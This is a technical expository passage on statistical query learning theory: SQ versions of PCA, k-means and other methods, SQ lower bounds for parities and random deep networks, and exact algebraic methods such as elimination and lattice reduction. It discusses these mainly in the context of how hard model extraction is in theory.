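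The matrix Bernstein inequality, which extends Hoeffding-style bounds to averages of matrices, covers other distributions. Assume that the examples are independent, the means are zero and the coordinates lie between −1 and 1, and let λ₁ be the largest eigenvalue of the true covariance matrix. A single example contributes the matrix xxᵀ, whose entries are the products x_i x_j. It stretches no vector by more than n, and its variance, in the sense that the inequality uses, is at most nλ₁. All eigenvalues are therefore within t of their true values, with probability at least 1 − δ, when

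m ≥ (2n/t²) · (λ₁ + t/3) · ln(2n/δ).

For n = 100, t = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and λ₁ = 1, that is about 17 million examples, roughly 150 times fewer than 2.4 billion.

This advantage depends on the assumption about λ₁. If all 100 coordinates are copies of one variable z, λ₁ is 100·E[z²] and can be as large as 100. The bound then rises to 1.7 billion, and the advantage almost disappears. In this case all the entries have the same sampling error, so the errors add up, and an error of 0.0001 in E[z²] produces an error of 0.01 in λ₁.

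Where a gap exists, it arises because the oracle's errors can be adversarial. Dudeja and Hsu (2020), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Tensor PCA*, isolated this effect in a simpler problem. Each example is an n × n matrix of Gaussian noise plus a fixed matrix vvᵀ, and the learner must find the hidden direction v. The oracle's errors can be only about as large as the sampling error of m examples, but their signs can be adversarial. Ordinary PCA on the average matrix succeeds with m proportional to n, while any SQ algorithm that makes polynomially many queries needs m to be about n². An SQ algorithm can detect that some direction is present with m of only about n, by querying the sum of the diagonal entries.

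Better-designed queries can't always close such gaps. Feldman and colleagues queried gradients efficiently by using Kashin's representation, which spreads a vector's length evenly over its coefficients. In the example with 100 coordinates, the entries of xxᵀ may already be spread that evenly, in which case the representation doesn't reduce the number of examples needed. Li, Nikolov and colleagues proved in *On Mean Estimation for General Norms with Statistical Queries* (2019) that the difficulty is general when error is measured by the spectral norm, the most a matrix can stretch a vector of length 1. The best SQ method treats the matrix as one long vector and applies the algorithm of Feldman and colleagues. For n × n matrices of spectral norm at most 1 and an error of 0.1, Dudeja and Hsu estimate that statistical queries need about n examples, while a plain average needs about log n. That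 lower bound is for random matrices in general, not specifically for the matrices xxᵀ that PCA averages.

### The power method

PCA can also run without the full covariance matrix. The power method starts with a random vector u of length 1, multiplies it by the matrix, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each multiplication stretches u most along the top eigenvector, so u gradually turns towards it. When the means are zero, the product is

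E[⟨x, u⟩·x],

a vector of n averages. One step therefore takes n queries, with the query function ⟨x, u⟩·x_i for coordinate i. With 100 coordinates these functions can reach ±10, so the learner divides them by 10 before querying and multiplies the answers, and their errors, by 10.

Hardt and Price proved in *The Noisy Power Method* (2013) that the method tolerates sufficiently small errors in every step, even adversarial ones. To reach an error of ε, it needs on the order of λ₁/(λ₁ − λ₂) · log(n/ε) steps, where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue. With n = 100, ε = 0.01 and a constant factor of 1, that is about 18 steps and 1,800 queries if λ₂ is half of λ₁, but 92 steps and 9,200 queries if λ₂ is 90% of λ₁. In the second case, querying all 5,050 products takes fewer queries. The power method saves more queries when n is large. Each round of queries also depends on earlier answers, so the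 simplest safe implementation uses a fresh sample for each step.

Hardt and Price place two limits on the error. Its length must be small compared with the gap λ₁ − λ₂, and its component along the top eigenvector must be smaller still, at most about (λ₁ − λ₂)/√n. The stricter limit matters at the start, when u is random and its overlap with the top eigenvector is only about 1/√n. Random errors satisfy it almost automatically, because a vector with no preferred direction has only about 1/√n of its length along any given direction, but adversarial errors can concentrate along the top eigenvector.

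This matters a lot in the problem that Dudeja and Hsu studied. With n = 100, the starting overlap with v is about 0.1. With 1,000 examples, the error vector in the first step has a length of about √(n/m) = 0.32. If it points in a random direction, only about 0.03 of it lies along v, so the overlap survives and grows. An adversarial oracle can point the whole error vector against v and cancel the overlap. The error vector becomes too short for this only above about n² = 10,000 examples.

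### Private databases and parallel computers

Blum and colleagues compiled their catalogue to protect privacy. In their setting, a trusted administrator holds a database and answers each query with a sum over its rows plus Gaussian noise. If the number of queries is small relative to the number of rows, noise below the ordinary sampling error is enough to hide individual entries. They justify PCA by saying that eigenvectors are "notoriously robust in the presence of independent, zero-mean noise". That claim is about random errors, so it doesn't establish that PCA is equally efficient with Kearns's oracle, whose errors may be neither independent nor zero on average.

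Some of their conversions change the algorithm. The perceptron, an early method for finding a flat boundary between two classes, corrects its weights using one misclassified example at a time. Blum and colleagues instead query the fraction of examples that the current weights misclassify, and then the average of those examples multiplied by their labels. Their version stops when too few misclassified examples remain for the average to be reliable. They also converted ID3, a method for building decision trees, but the converted version can't keep splitting the data into very small groups.

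In *Map-Reduce for Machine Learning on Multicore*, Chu, Kim and colleagues (2006) wrote ten methods in what they call summation form to make them run faster. Each processor core adds up its share of the data, and the program then combines the totals. Training a neural network this way was 54 times faster on 64 simulated cores. They implemented independent component analysis (ICA), which separates mixed signals, with full-batch gradient steps because stochastic ones are hard to run in parallel. The post *Hadoop AllReduce and Terascale Learning* criticises this kind of rewriting as inefficient, though it accepts that many learning algorithms can take SQ form.

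Chu and colleagues show that any SQ algorithm has a summation form. But a method with a summation form is not always an efficient SQ algorithm, because the sums in their paper are exact and an SQ algorithm has to tolerate errors. For example, a method that depends on the twentieth digit of a sum does not qualify.

Reyzin's survey also lists expectation-maximisation, simulated annealing and Markov chain Monte Carlo, which explores possible solutions by random steps. Reyzin cites Blum and colleagues for PCA, k-means, ICA, naive Bayes and neural networks, but the conversions of the last three are in the paper by Chu and colleagues.

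### Four more methods as sums

**Least squares** fits a linear function ⟨θ, x⟩ to a numerical label y. The best θ is A⁻¹b, where

A = E[xxᵀ] and b = E[y·x].

A contains n(n + 1)/2 different averages and b contains n. Only the averages in b involve the label, and they are correlational queries. The main weakness is that inverting A can amplify errors. If A has an eigenvalue of 0.001, the inverse multiplies errors along the corresponding eigenvector by 1,000. Gradient descent on the squared loss avoids the inverse and can reach a low loss at a tolerance that does not depend on n, though the θ it finds may still be wrong in directions where the inputs hardly vary.

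**Naive Bayes** predicts a class by treating the features as independent once the class is known. With two classes and n binary features, the learner queries the probability of one class and the probability that each feature is 1 together with each class, which takes 2n + 1 queries in a single round. If a rare feature has a probability of 0.0005 and the tolerance is 0.001, the oracle may return zero. Because Naive Bayes multiplies its estimates, one false zero can make a class's score zero whatever the other features are.

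**k-means** divides the data into k clusters. It assigns each input to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the mean of its cluster and repeats. The learner knows the current centres, so whether x belongs to cluster j is a function of x alone. Write this function as a_j(x), with the value 1 for members and 0 for other inputs. The new centre is

E[a_j(x)·x] / E[a_j(x)].

Each step takes k queries for the denominators and kn for the numerators. If a cluster holds 1% of the data, dividing by 0.01 multiplies any error in the numerator by 100, so a tolerance of 0.001 allows an error of 0.1 or more in each coordinate of the centre. That tolerance is usually treated as equivalent to a sample of a million examples, but such a sample would contain 10,000 members of the cluster and locate each coordinate to within about 0.01.

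This difference arises even without adversarial errors, because a fixed tolerance does not reflect how accurately a sample measures rare events. Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues corrected for this with an oracle called VSTAT in *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Cliques* (2012). For a query function with values between 0 and 1 and a true average of p, VSTAT may err by at most the larger of 1/m and √(p(1 − p)/m). With p = 0.01 and m = 1,000,000, that is about 0.0001, compared with a fixed tolerance of 0.001. Dudeja and Hsu used the same oracle, so their gap comes from the direction of the errors and not from an overly large tolerance.

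**Expectation-maximisation**, in the version that Chu and colleagues give, fits a mixture of k Gaussian distributions. It resembles k-means, but it replaces a_j(x) with a weight w_j(x) between 0 and 1, the probability under the current parameters that x came from component j. The learner queries

E[w_j(x)], E[w_j(x)·x_i] and E[w_j(x)·x_i x_l]

for every component and every pair of coordinates. Dividing the second by the first gives the component's new means. Dividing the third by the first and subtracting the product of the new means of coordinates i and l gives their new covariance. Errors can leave an estimated covariance matrix with a negative eigenvalue, which no real distribution has, and the learner must repair it before the next step.

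### Data access and strength

A method fits the statistical query (SQ) model because of how it accesses its data, which does not by itself make it weak. Least squares needs only averages, yet it can almost perfectly copy a victim that returns ⟨θ, x⟩ if the inputs vary enough in every direction. An SQ lower bound limits least squares or k-means only on the class of problems that the bound covers.

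A method labeled SQ can also beat SQ bounds when it runs on real data. In the problem that Dudeja and Hsu studied, ordinary PCA needs about n examples, while every efficient SQ algorithm needs about n². They concede that their bound is therefore no evidence that the problem is computationally hard. The bound does show what happens when errors don't follow the assumed random pattern. Needing n times fewer examples would barely help an attack that needs exponentially many, but it can determine whether an attack that needs polynomially many is practical.

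Some computations need more than averages over single examples. *On the Power of Learning from k-Wise Queries* (Feldman and Ghazi, 2017) studies queries about several examples at once, such as the probability that two random examples are identical. Single-example queries can still estimate that probability with polynomial overhead. The paper's main example of a method that needs multi-example queries is Gaussian elimination, which solves many equations together.

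The table lists what each conversion requires for inputs with n coordinates. The totals in brackets are for n = 100 and k = 10.

| Method | What the learner queries | Queries per step | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, full matrix | Each coordinate and each product of two | n + n(n + 1)/2, once (5,150) | Errors small compared with the gap between eigenvalues |
| PCA, power method | ⟨x, u⟩·x_i, means known to be zero | n (100) | As above, with even smaller errors along the top eigenvector |
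| Least squares | Products of two coordinates; label times each coordinate | n(n + 1)/2 + n, once (5,150) | No eigenvalue of A close to zero |
| Naive Bayes, two classes | Class; each 0-or-1 feature together with each class | 2n + 1, once (201) | Tolerance well below the probabilities that matter |
| k-means | Cluster membership; membership times each coordinate | k + kn (1,010) | No very small clusters |
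| Expectation-maximisation, k Gaussians | Weights; weights times coordinates and their products | k(1 + n + n(n + 1)/2) (51,510) | No very rare components; valid covariance estimates |
| Perceptron, averaged version | Whether x is misclassified; the same times y·x_i | 1 + n (101) | A clear margin between the classes; enough misclassified examples |

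## Parity functions: a class that SQ algorithms cannot learn

A parity function depends on a fixed set of positions in a string of n bits. It equals +1 if an even number of those positions contain a 1, and −1 if an odd number do. There are 2ⁿ parity functions on n bits, one for each set of positions. They are the standard example of a class that is easy to learn from individual examples but not from statistical queries.

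The table compares two parities on three bits:

| Input | Parity of bits 1 and 2 | Parity of bits 2 and 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 001 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 010 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 011 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 100 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 101 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 110 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 111 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Four products are +1 and four are −1, so under uniform inputs the average product is zero and the two functions are uncorrelated. The same holds for any two different parities. Their product is the parity of the positions in exactly one of the two sets. Flipping the bit at one of those positions changes the product's sign, so the inputs form pairs whose products cancel.

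A hypothesis that identifies almost all of the relevant positions is therefore no more accurate than random guessing. If the target is the parity of 30 positions, the parity of any 29 of them agrees with it on exactly half of all inputs.

### The SQ dimension and its bound

The SQ dimension measures how many nearly uncorrelated functions a class contains. For a given input distribution, it is the largest number d such that the class contains d functions whose pairwise correlations all lie between −1/d and 1/d. Under uniform inputs, the parities on n bits have SQ dimension 2ⁿ.

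Blum, Furst and colleagues (1994), in *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis*, introduced this measure and proved a lower bound from it. In the form that Reyzin gives, an SQ algorithm that never uses a tolerance below τ needs at least

(dτ² − 1)/2

queries to find a hypothesis whose correlation with the target is at least τ. This is a very modest goal: for τ = 0.001, it means being right on 50.05% of inputs.

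*Characterizing Statistical Query Learning* (Szörényi, 2009) gives a short proof for correlational queries. It considers d candidate targets with pairwise correlations of at most 1/d and an oracle that answers 0 whenever the tolerance allows it. An answer of 0 to a query function g rules out a candidate f only if E[g·f] is above τ or below −τ. Let a be the number of candidates with E[g·f] above τ, and let F be the sum of those candidates.

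1. Adding up the a correlations gives E[g·F] > aτ.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E[g·F]² ≤ E[g²]·E[F²]. Since g lies between −1 and 1, E[g²] is at most 1.
3. Multiplying out F² gives a² products. Each of the a functions has a correlation of 1 with itself, and the other a(a − 1) correlations are at most 1/d. Therefore E[F²] ≤ a + a²/d.

Together, these steps give a²τ² < a + a²/d. Dividing by a and rearranging gives

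a < d/(dτ² − 1),

provided that dτ² is greater than 1. The same limit applies to candidates with a correlation below −τ. An answer of 0 therefore rules out at most 2d/(dτ² − 1) candidates, and ruling out all d takes at least (dτ² − 1)/2 queries.

The learner can stop slightly earlier, because it only has to output a hypothesis. But the hypothesis is also a function between −1 and 1, so it has a correlation above τ with fewer than d/(dτ² − 1) candidates. If more candidates than that remain, at least one of them fits every answer and has a correlation of at most τ with the hypothesis. Allowing for the earlier stop lowers the bound by only half a query.

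The argument also covers general statistical queries when the labels are ±1 and the learner knows the input distribution. Each query then depends on the label only through one correlation, which the oracle can treat as 0.

The bound for parities also applies to any class that contains them. Reyzin gives the example of finite automata, machines that read an input one bit at a time. An automaton with about 2n states can compute any parity on n bits by tracking its position and whether the number of 1s so far, among the bits included in the parity, is even or odd.

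However, a class with a low SQ dimension can be hard to copy accurately. Reyzin describes functions of the form "bit 1 is 1, or a certain parity is odd". Any two different such functions have a correlation of at least ½, so the SQ dimension is at most 2. Always answering "true" is right on 75% of inputs for almost every function in the class. Doing much better requires learning the parity, which again takes exponentially many queries at any reasonable tolerance. An attacker could therefore reach 75% fidelity without any queries, but could not reach 90% with an efficient SQ algorithm.

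### Sixty bits

For parities on 60 bits, d is 2⁶⁰, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. At a tolerance of 0.001, an answer of 0 rules out at most about two million candidates, so the learner needs about 6 × 10¹¹ queries.

The number of queries is a bigger obstacle than the number of examples. By the Hoeffding calculation for queries fixed in advance, about 62 million examples are enough to answer all those queries with a 5% chance of failure. But evaluating each query on each example would take about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ steps. Every ten additional bits multiply the number of queries by about a thousand, so at 100 bits there are 6 × 10²³ queries.

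A smaller tolerance weakens the bound. With 60-bit inputs, the bound becomes trivial once τ falls to about 10⁻⁹, but estimating an average that precisely takes on the order of 10¹⁸ examples.

### Gaussian elimination

The same problem is easy for an algorithm with access to individual examples. We can write the labels as 0 for even and 1 for odd, and define c_i as 1 if position i belongs to the target's set and 0 otherwise. Each example then gives a linear equation in the unknowns c₁ to c_n, modulo 2 (where 1 + 1 = 0).

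Suppose a learner of a three-bit parity sees the inputs 110, 011 and 111 with the labels 1, 1 and 0. The equations are

- c₁ + c₂ = 1
- c₂ + c₃ = 1
- c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 0

Adding the top equation to the bottom one cancels c₁ and c₂ and leaves c₃ = 1. The middle equation then gives c₂ = 0, and the top one gives c₁ = 1, so the target is the parity of bits 1 and 3.

For 60 bits, the learner needs 60 independent equations. With random inputs, it gets them after about 61.6 examples on average, and 70 examples are enough with probability above 99.9%. Solving the system takes on the order of 60³, or 216,000, bit operations.

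Gaussian elimination is not an SQ algorithm because it adds together particular examples, chosen so that their bits cancel, and uses the exact sum of their labels. A statistical query doesn't let the learner pick out individual examples or get exact sums of their labels. For all but a tiny share of the possible parities, the part of a query's answer that depends on the label is also smaller than the tolerance.

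Queries about several examples at once help only if each query covers many examples. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2003), in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, proved that single-example queries can replace queries about k examples if the learner only has to do slightly better than guessing. As Feldman and Ghazi summarise the result, this multiplies the number of queries by about 2ᵏ and divides the tolerance by 2ᵏ. For k = 10, the factor is about a thousand. Gaussian elimination on 60 bits may combine all 60 equations, which would make the factor 2⁶⁰, the number of parity functions in the class.

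### What noise does

In learning parity with noise (LPN), each label is wrong with some probability η, independently of the others. Kearns designed the SQ model to handle this kind of error. Random flips multiply every correlation with the label by 1 − 2η, so if η is known, dividing by that factor recovers the noise-free correlation. At η = 0.25, the factor is ½, and the learner needs about four times as many examples for the same precision.

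Elimination has no such correction. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman show that the sum of s noisy labels is correct with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2η)ˢ.

On 60 bits, elimination typically determines each unknown from a sum of about 30 labels. At η = 0.25, such a sum is correct with probability 50.00000005%.

If the noise is low, a learner can try again with different examples. At a noise rate of 1%, 60 labels are all correct with probability 55%, so a few attempts should find the parity, and further examples can confirm it. At 25%, the probability falls to about 1 in 31 million, and for 500 bits it is below 1 in 10⁶². *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise* (2024) improves on this approach for parities that depend on only k of the n bits. Its algorithm picks a subset of the positions, assumes that it contains all k, and solves the smaller system by elimination. This is faster than earlier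 methods at noise rates below about √(k/n).

For higher noise, Blum, Kalai and Wasserman found a way to cancel bits while adding far fewer examples:

1. Divide each input into a blocks of b bits, and draw a·2ᵇ examples.
2. Group the examples by their last block. In each group, add one example to all the others, including the labels, then discard it. The last block of every sum is now zero.
3. Repeat this for the next block, until only the first block can contain a 1.
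4. Look for the string 100…0 among the results, which appears with a probability of about 63%. Its label is a vote on whether position 1 belongs to the target's set.
5. Repeat with fresh examples until the majority is reliable, and do the same for the other positions.

With a blocks, each final string is a sum of only 2^(a−1) examples. For 60 bits in three blocks of 20, a round starts with about 3.1 million examples and produces sums of four. At 25% noise, each vote has a 53% chance of being correct, so several thousand votes are enough to determine one bit of the parity. Using more blocks reduces the number of examples per round but makes each vote less reliable. With the best number of blocks, the running time and the number of examples are both 2^O(n/log n), whereas trying every parity takes time of about 2ⁿ.

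Grouping examples by their contents is a form of bucketing. Like elimination, bucketing does not fit the SQ model. The algorithm gave the first known example of a class that can be learned efficiently with noise but not with statistical queries. The class consists of parities that depend only on the first k bits, where k is about log n · log log n. It contains about n^(log log n) functions, more than any polynomial in n, so no efficient SQ algorithm can learn it. But the algorithm's running time, 2^O(k/log k), is polynomial in n for this k.

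The class is artificial, and the difference is small at realistic sizes. With base-2 logarithms and a constant factor of 1, n = 65,536 gives k = 64, so the class contains only n⁴ functions. Bshouty and Feldman later proved a similar separation for extended statistical queries.

No one knows a polynomial-time algorithm that learns parities on all n bits under a constant rate of noise. *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026) lists this problem, learning parity with noise (LPN), as open. Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, describe its hardness as a foundational assumption in cryptography. Noise therefore appears to make parities hard for every kind of algorithm, not just the restricted ones that cannot learn them even without noise.

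### Lattice basis reduction

For many years, parities and similar systems of linear equations were the main examples of problems where an exact method beats SQ bounds. Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, added a very different one. Their targets are

cos(2πγ⟨w, x⟩),

where x has d independent Gaussian coordinates (d is now the length of the input), w is an unknown vector of length 1, and γ sets how fast the function oscillates. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can approximate such a function well. When γ grows polynomially with d, lower bounds for SQ and gradient-based methods apply even if the labels contain no noise.

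Song and colleagues recover w from d + 1 examples. A label of 0.5, for instance, means that γ⟨w, x⟩ is K + 1/6 or K − 1/6 for some unknown whole number K. In general, example i gives

γ⟨w, x_i⟩ = K_i + s_i t_i,

where t_i comes from the label and s_i is an unknown sign. Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions satisfy a linear relation, λ₁x₁ + … + λ_(d+1)x_(d+1) = 0, and the learner can compute its coefficients from the inputs. The products ⟨w, x_i⟩ must satisfy the same relation, so

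Σ λ_i(K_i + s_i t_i) = 0.

The only unknowns here are whole numbers. The LLL algorithm, which Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published in 1982, can find them. It searches for short vectors in a lattice, the set of all whole-number combinations of some given vectors. With enough digits of precision, the correct K_i and s_i are essentially the only small whole numbers that satisfy the equation, apart from the same numbers with all signs reversed. The learner then solves linear equations for w. Whether it gets w or −w doesn't matter, because both give the same cosine.

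The guarantee holds only for label errors of up to about exp(−d³), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For d = 10, the labels must be correct to more than 400 decimal digits. Song and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these functions when the errors are only polynomially small and γ is at least 2√d, provided that certain lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves a similar result for networks with one hidden layer, even when the noise is smaller than any inverse polynomial in d.

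*Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (Zadik, Song and colleagues, 2021) uses LLL to separate certain Gaussian clusters with d + 1 examples, where earlier efficient methods needed about d². It lists other problems LLL has solved, including phase retrieval, which recovers w from the absolute values |⟨w, x⟩|. It also compares LLL with Gaussian elimination, since both depend on exact algebraic structure and fail under a small amount of noise. The clustering result does not beat a known SQ bound, because the hard cases behind those bounds include noise.

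These hardness results are closely related to learning with errors (LWE), a version of LPN with arithmetic modulo a larger number q and small additive errors instead of flipped labels. *Near-Optimal Time-Sparsity Trade-Offs for Solving Noisy Linear Equations* (2024) describes two exact methods for LWE: an algebraic algorithm by Sanjeev Arora and Rong Ge, which takes about nᴮ steps for errors of size B, and lattice reduction, which works if q is exponentially larger than B. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm that distinguishes LWE data from random data in time 2^Θ(n/ln ln n) for two ranges of parameters. This is only slightly below exponential, since ln ln n grows so slowly that it is about 1.9 for n = 1,000.

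### Exact answers from a victim model

Training data usually contains noise because people mislabel examples and measurements contain errors. In model extraction, the victim's answer is the correct label by definition, even when it is factually wrong. A victim that always returns the same answer to the same input therefore gives the attacker noise-free examples. If it computed a parity on 60 bits, an attacker could copy it perfectly from its answers to about 70 random inputs, or 60 chosen ones, despite the SQ bound of 6 × 10¹¹ queries.

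Rounding can change a numerical score but not a label of +1 or −1. A 32-bit floating-point number has about 7 significant decimal digits and a 64-bit number about 16. Both are far less precise than the lattice guarantee requires for a cosine victim with ten inputs. The guarantee gives only a sufficient condition, so lattice reduction may tolerate somewhat larger errors in practice, but its proven advantage over SQ algorithms does not extend to this victim at either precision.

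The attacker also needs to know the exact form of the victim's function. Elimination works because every label is a sum of unknown bits modulo 2, and the lattice method works because the cosine repeats at regular intervals. Neither method works on an image classifier whose scores follow no such equation. To avoid an SQ bound this way, an attacker has to find exact structure in the victim's architecture, such as the piecewise linear output of a ReLU network.

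## Random deep networks: the lower bound applied to extraction

The theorem that Jagielski and colleagues applied to extraction concerns deep neural networks with random weights. In *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (2019), Das, Gollapudi and colleagues proved that the difficulty of learning these networks with SQ algorithms grows exponentially with the number of layers.

The network takes n inputs, each +1 or −1, and has h layers. Every layer has n units except the last, which has one. Each unit computes a randomly weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sign of that sum. The learner knows this design but not the weights.

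The paper's formal definition draws the weights uniformly between 0 and 1, but its introduction, proofs and experiments use Gaussian weights with mean zero. The theorem needs the Gaussian version. With only positive weights, most units in the first layer output the sign of the unweighted sum of the inputs, and by the second layer nearly all units do. The network then computes little more than a majority vote over its inputs, which is easy to learn.

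### How each layer separates two inputs

Let c = cos θ, where θ is the angle between two inputs x and y. For vectors of +1s and −1s, c is the share of positions where they agree minus the share where they differ, so two inputs that agree in 95% of positions have c = 0.9.

A unit with Gaussian weights splits the space along a flat boundary in a random direction, which separates x from y with probability θ/π. The average product of the unit's two outputs is therefore

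1 − 2θ/π = (2/π)·arcsin(c).

The cosine after the layer is the mean of this product over n units, so it has the same expected value. If we ignore random fluctuations, a cosine of 0.9 falls to 0.71 after one layer, 0.51 after two and 0.34 after three, and drops below 0.01 at the eleventh. Once c is small, arcsin(c) is close to c, so each further layer multiplies the cosine by about 2/π, or 0.64.

Even inputs that differ in a single bit separate quickly. With n = 512, their cosine similarity starts at 0.996 and falls to 0.94, 0.79, 0.58 and 0.39 over the first four layers. Das and colleagues show that the number of layers in this early phase grows only as log log n.

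In a real network, the cosine fluctuates around its expected value by about 1/√n, or 0.04 for 512 units. After about eight layers, these fluctuations exceed the expected value, and the cosine in any one network stops shrinking. The average over all random networks keeps shrinking because the arcsine is symmetric, which means that cosines of 0.04 and −0.04 lead to opposite results that cancel. Das and colleagues prove that the asymmetry of the cosine's distribution falls by at least a constant factor in each layer.

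The proof also has to allow for two inputs that produce identical outputs in some layer, since no later layer can separate them. Two inputs that differ in one of 512 bits have about a 1 in 2 million chance of producing identical outputs in the first layer. This probability falls exponentially with √n, so the theorem holds for depths well below √n.

### From small cosines to a lower bound

Let f be the random network and g any fixed function with values between −1 and 1. The correlation between them is E[g(x)f(x)]. Squaring it and averaging over the random weights gives an average over pairs of inputs:

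g(x)·g(y) · (average of f(x)f(y) over the weights).

Das and colleagues use half of the 2ⁿ inputs, leaving out the opposite of each, because f(−x) is always −f(x). The average of f(x)f(y) is 1 when x and y are the same input, which is true of only one in 2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs. For every other pair, the average is exponentially small in h. The average squared correlation between g and the network is therefore at most some ε that shrinks exponentially with depth.

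The rest of the argument resembles the one for parities, with an average over random networks in place of the SQ dimension. Correlational queries are again enough, and the oracle again answers 0 to everything. The algorithm then submits a fixed list of k query functions and outputs a fixed hypothesis. It can succeed on a particular network only if

- one of the query functions has a correlation with the network above the tolerance τ, so that 0 is not a permitted answer, or
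- the hypothesis itself has the required correlation with the network, which is its advantage over guessing.

Let M be the larger of 1/τ and 1/advantage. By Markov's inequality, each of the k + 1 functions reaches a squared correlation of 1/M² on at most a share εM² of the random networks. An algorithm that succeeds on at least half of them therefore needs

(k + 1)·M² ≥ 1/(2ε),

and the right-hand side grows exponentially with depth.

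This version of the last step follows Agarwal, Awasthi and Kale (2020), in *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks*. They point out that the original theorem showed only that the class as a whole is hard, whereas theirs shows that a randomly drawn network is hard with constant probability. Das and colleagues also print the bound as e^O(h), which is not a lower bound because O(h) limits the exponent only from above. They clearly meant Ω(h), which Agarwal and colleagues use.

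### A linear function does as well as the bound allows

An algorithm with few queries and a moderate tolerance can still do slightly better than guessing. Das and colleagues remove the sign functions from the network, which leaves a linear function, the product of all the weight matrices. Each layer multiplies this function's correlation with the real network by √(2/π), or about 0.8, so at depth h the correlation is about 0.8ʰ. A learner can look for such a linear function with n correlational queries, each estimating the average product of the label and one input coordinate.

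The square of √(2/π) is 2/π, the factor by which each layer shrinks the cosines. The upper and lower bounds therefore change with depth at the same rate and differ only by a factor polynomial in n. The table assumes that ε is exactly (2/π)ʰ, which ignores the early phase for similar inputs.

| Depth | Average squared correlation, ε | Correlation of the linear function | Queries needed at tolerance 0.001 |
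|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.10 | no bound |
| 20 | 0.00012 | 0.011 | no bound |
| 50 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000013 | 3,200 |
| 100 | 2.4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹³ |

The last column is for a learner that aims for a correlation of at least 0.001. Below about 32 layers, the inequality places no limit on such a learner.

### Experiments with teachers and students

Das and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training could copy random networks. Each "teacher" network had 512 inputs, 50 units per layer and between 2 and 20 layers, with sign, ReLU or sigmoid units (a sigmoid is a smooth step from 0 to 1). The teacher labelled 10 million random inputs as positive or negative, and a "student" network trained on these labels. The student's design could use the teacher's architecture and activation function, but not its weights. Sign units have no useful derivative, so students of sign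 teachers used ReLU units instead. The researchers tuned the training settings and tried dropout, batch normalisation and skip connections.

Das and colleagues measured success by AUC, the probability that the student ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was close to 1 for shallow teachers and fell to 0.5 as depth increased. The decline was fairly steady for sign and ReLU teachers. Students of sigmoid teachers still reached 0.95 at depth 11, then dropped abruptly to 0.5 for deeper teachers, which the researchers could not explain. Students with up to twice the teacher's width, or with extra layers, did no better.

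The paper presents these results as support for the theorem, and their direction does match, but the theorem can't account for failures at these depths. Ten million examples estimate an average to within about 0.0003, which makes 1/τ² about 10⁷, while 1/(2ε) at depth 20 is only about 4,200. The inequality would therefore allow a successful SQ algorithm at every depth tested. The teachers were also much narrower than their inputs, whereas the theorem assumes equal widths. The experiments show that well-tuned gradient descent fails on random networks much shallower than those the theorem covers, but they don't rule out success by other SQ algorithms.

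### ReLU networks and an unsettled conjecture

Most victim models use ReLU or similar units, not sign units. An unmodified ReLU layer has the opposite effect on the cosine because its outputs are never negative. Two perpendicular inputs have a cosine of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, approaching 1 as depth increases. A very deep random ReLU network therefore gives nearly the same output for almost all inputs, which makes it easy to copy.

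Das and colleagues therefore normalise the ReLU, shifting and scaling its output to have mean 0 and variance 1 for Gaussian inputs. The expected cosine after a layer is then

(√(1 − c²) + (π − arccos c)·c − 1)/(π − 1).

Starting from a cosine of 0.9, this gives 0.87, 0.83 and 0.78 over the next three layers. The cosine falls below 0.01 at layer 23, which takes about twice as many layers as with sign units. Das and colleagues proved that the expected cosine never grows in magnitude from one layer to the next. They could not control the fluctuations around it, so they only conjectured that the cosine decays exponentially over many layers. If the conjecture holds, the SQ bound for ReLU networks follows as before.

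Agarwal and colleagues state a theorem that covers this case. It applies to any non-linear activation function that is normalised in the same way and has no heavy tails, provided that the network also rescales each layer's output to length 1. Under these conditions, an algorithm with 1/polynomial tolerance needs a number of queries exponential in the depth to reach a correlation of 1/polynomial. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (Daniely and Vardi, 2020) cites the result as extending the bound to ReLU networks.

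One condition is that the layers are very wide. The required width is proportional to L/(μ²δ²), where L is the depth, μ measures how far the activation is from linear (about 0.27 for ReLU), and 1 − δ is the largest cosine between two different inputs. For inputs of 512 binary values, 20 layers and a constant factor of 1, the required width is about 18 million units per layer. The argument would probably still hold with much narrower layers, since random inputs are hardly ever as similar as the closest possible pair.

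A more serious problem is a gap in the printed proof, at the point where Das and colleagues got stuck. The proof bounds the average cosine, then uses that bound for the average absolute value of the cosine. In a network with m units per layer, the average absolute value can't fall much below 1/√m, however many layers there are.

For ReLU units, even the average with its sign appears to stop shrinking. When c is small, the formula above is approximately

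0.73c + 0.23c².

The squared term is positive whether c is positive or negative, so fluctuations in the two directions don't cancel, whereas with sign units they do. By this calculation, the average cosine levels off at about 2/m, or 0.004 for 512 units. The conjecture would then be false as written for networks of fixed width once the depth is well beyond log m. A learner could also use one query to find which label is slightly more common and always answer with that label, which would give a correlation of about 1/√m.

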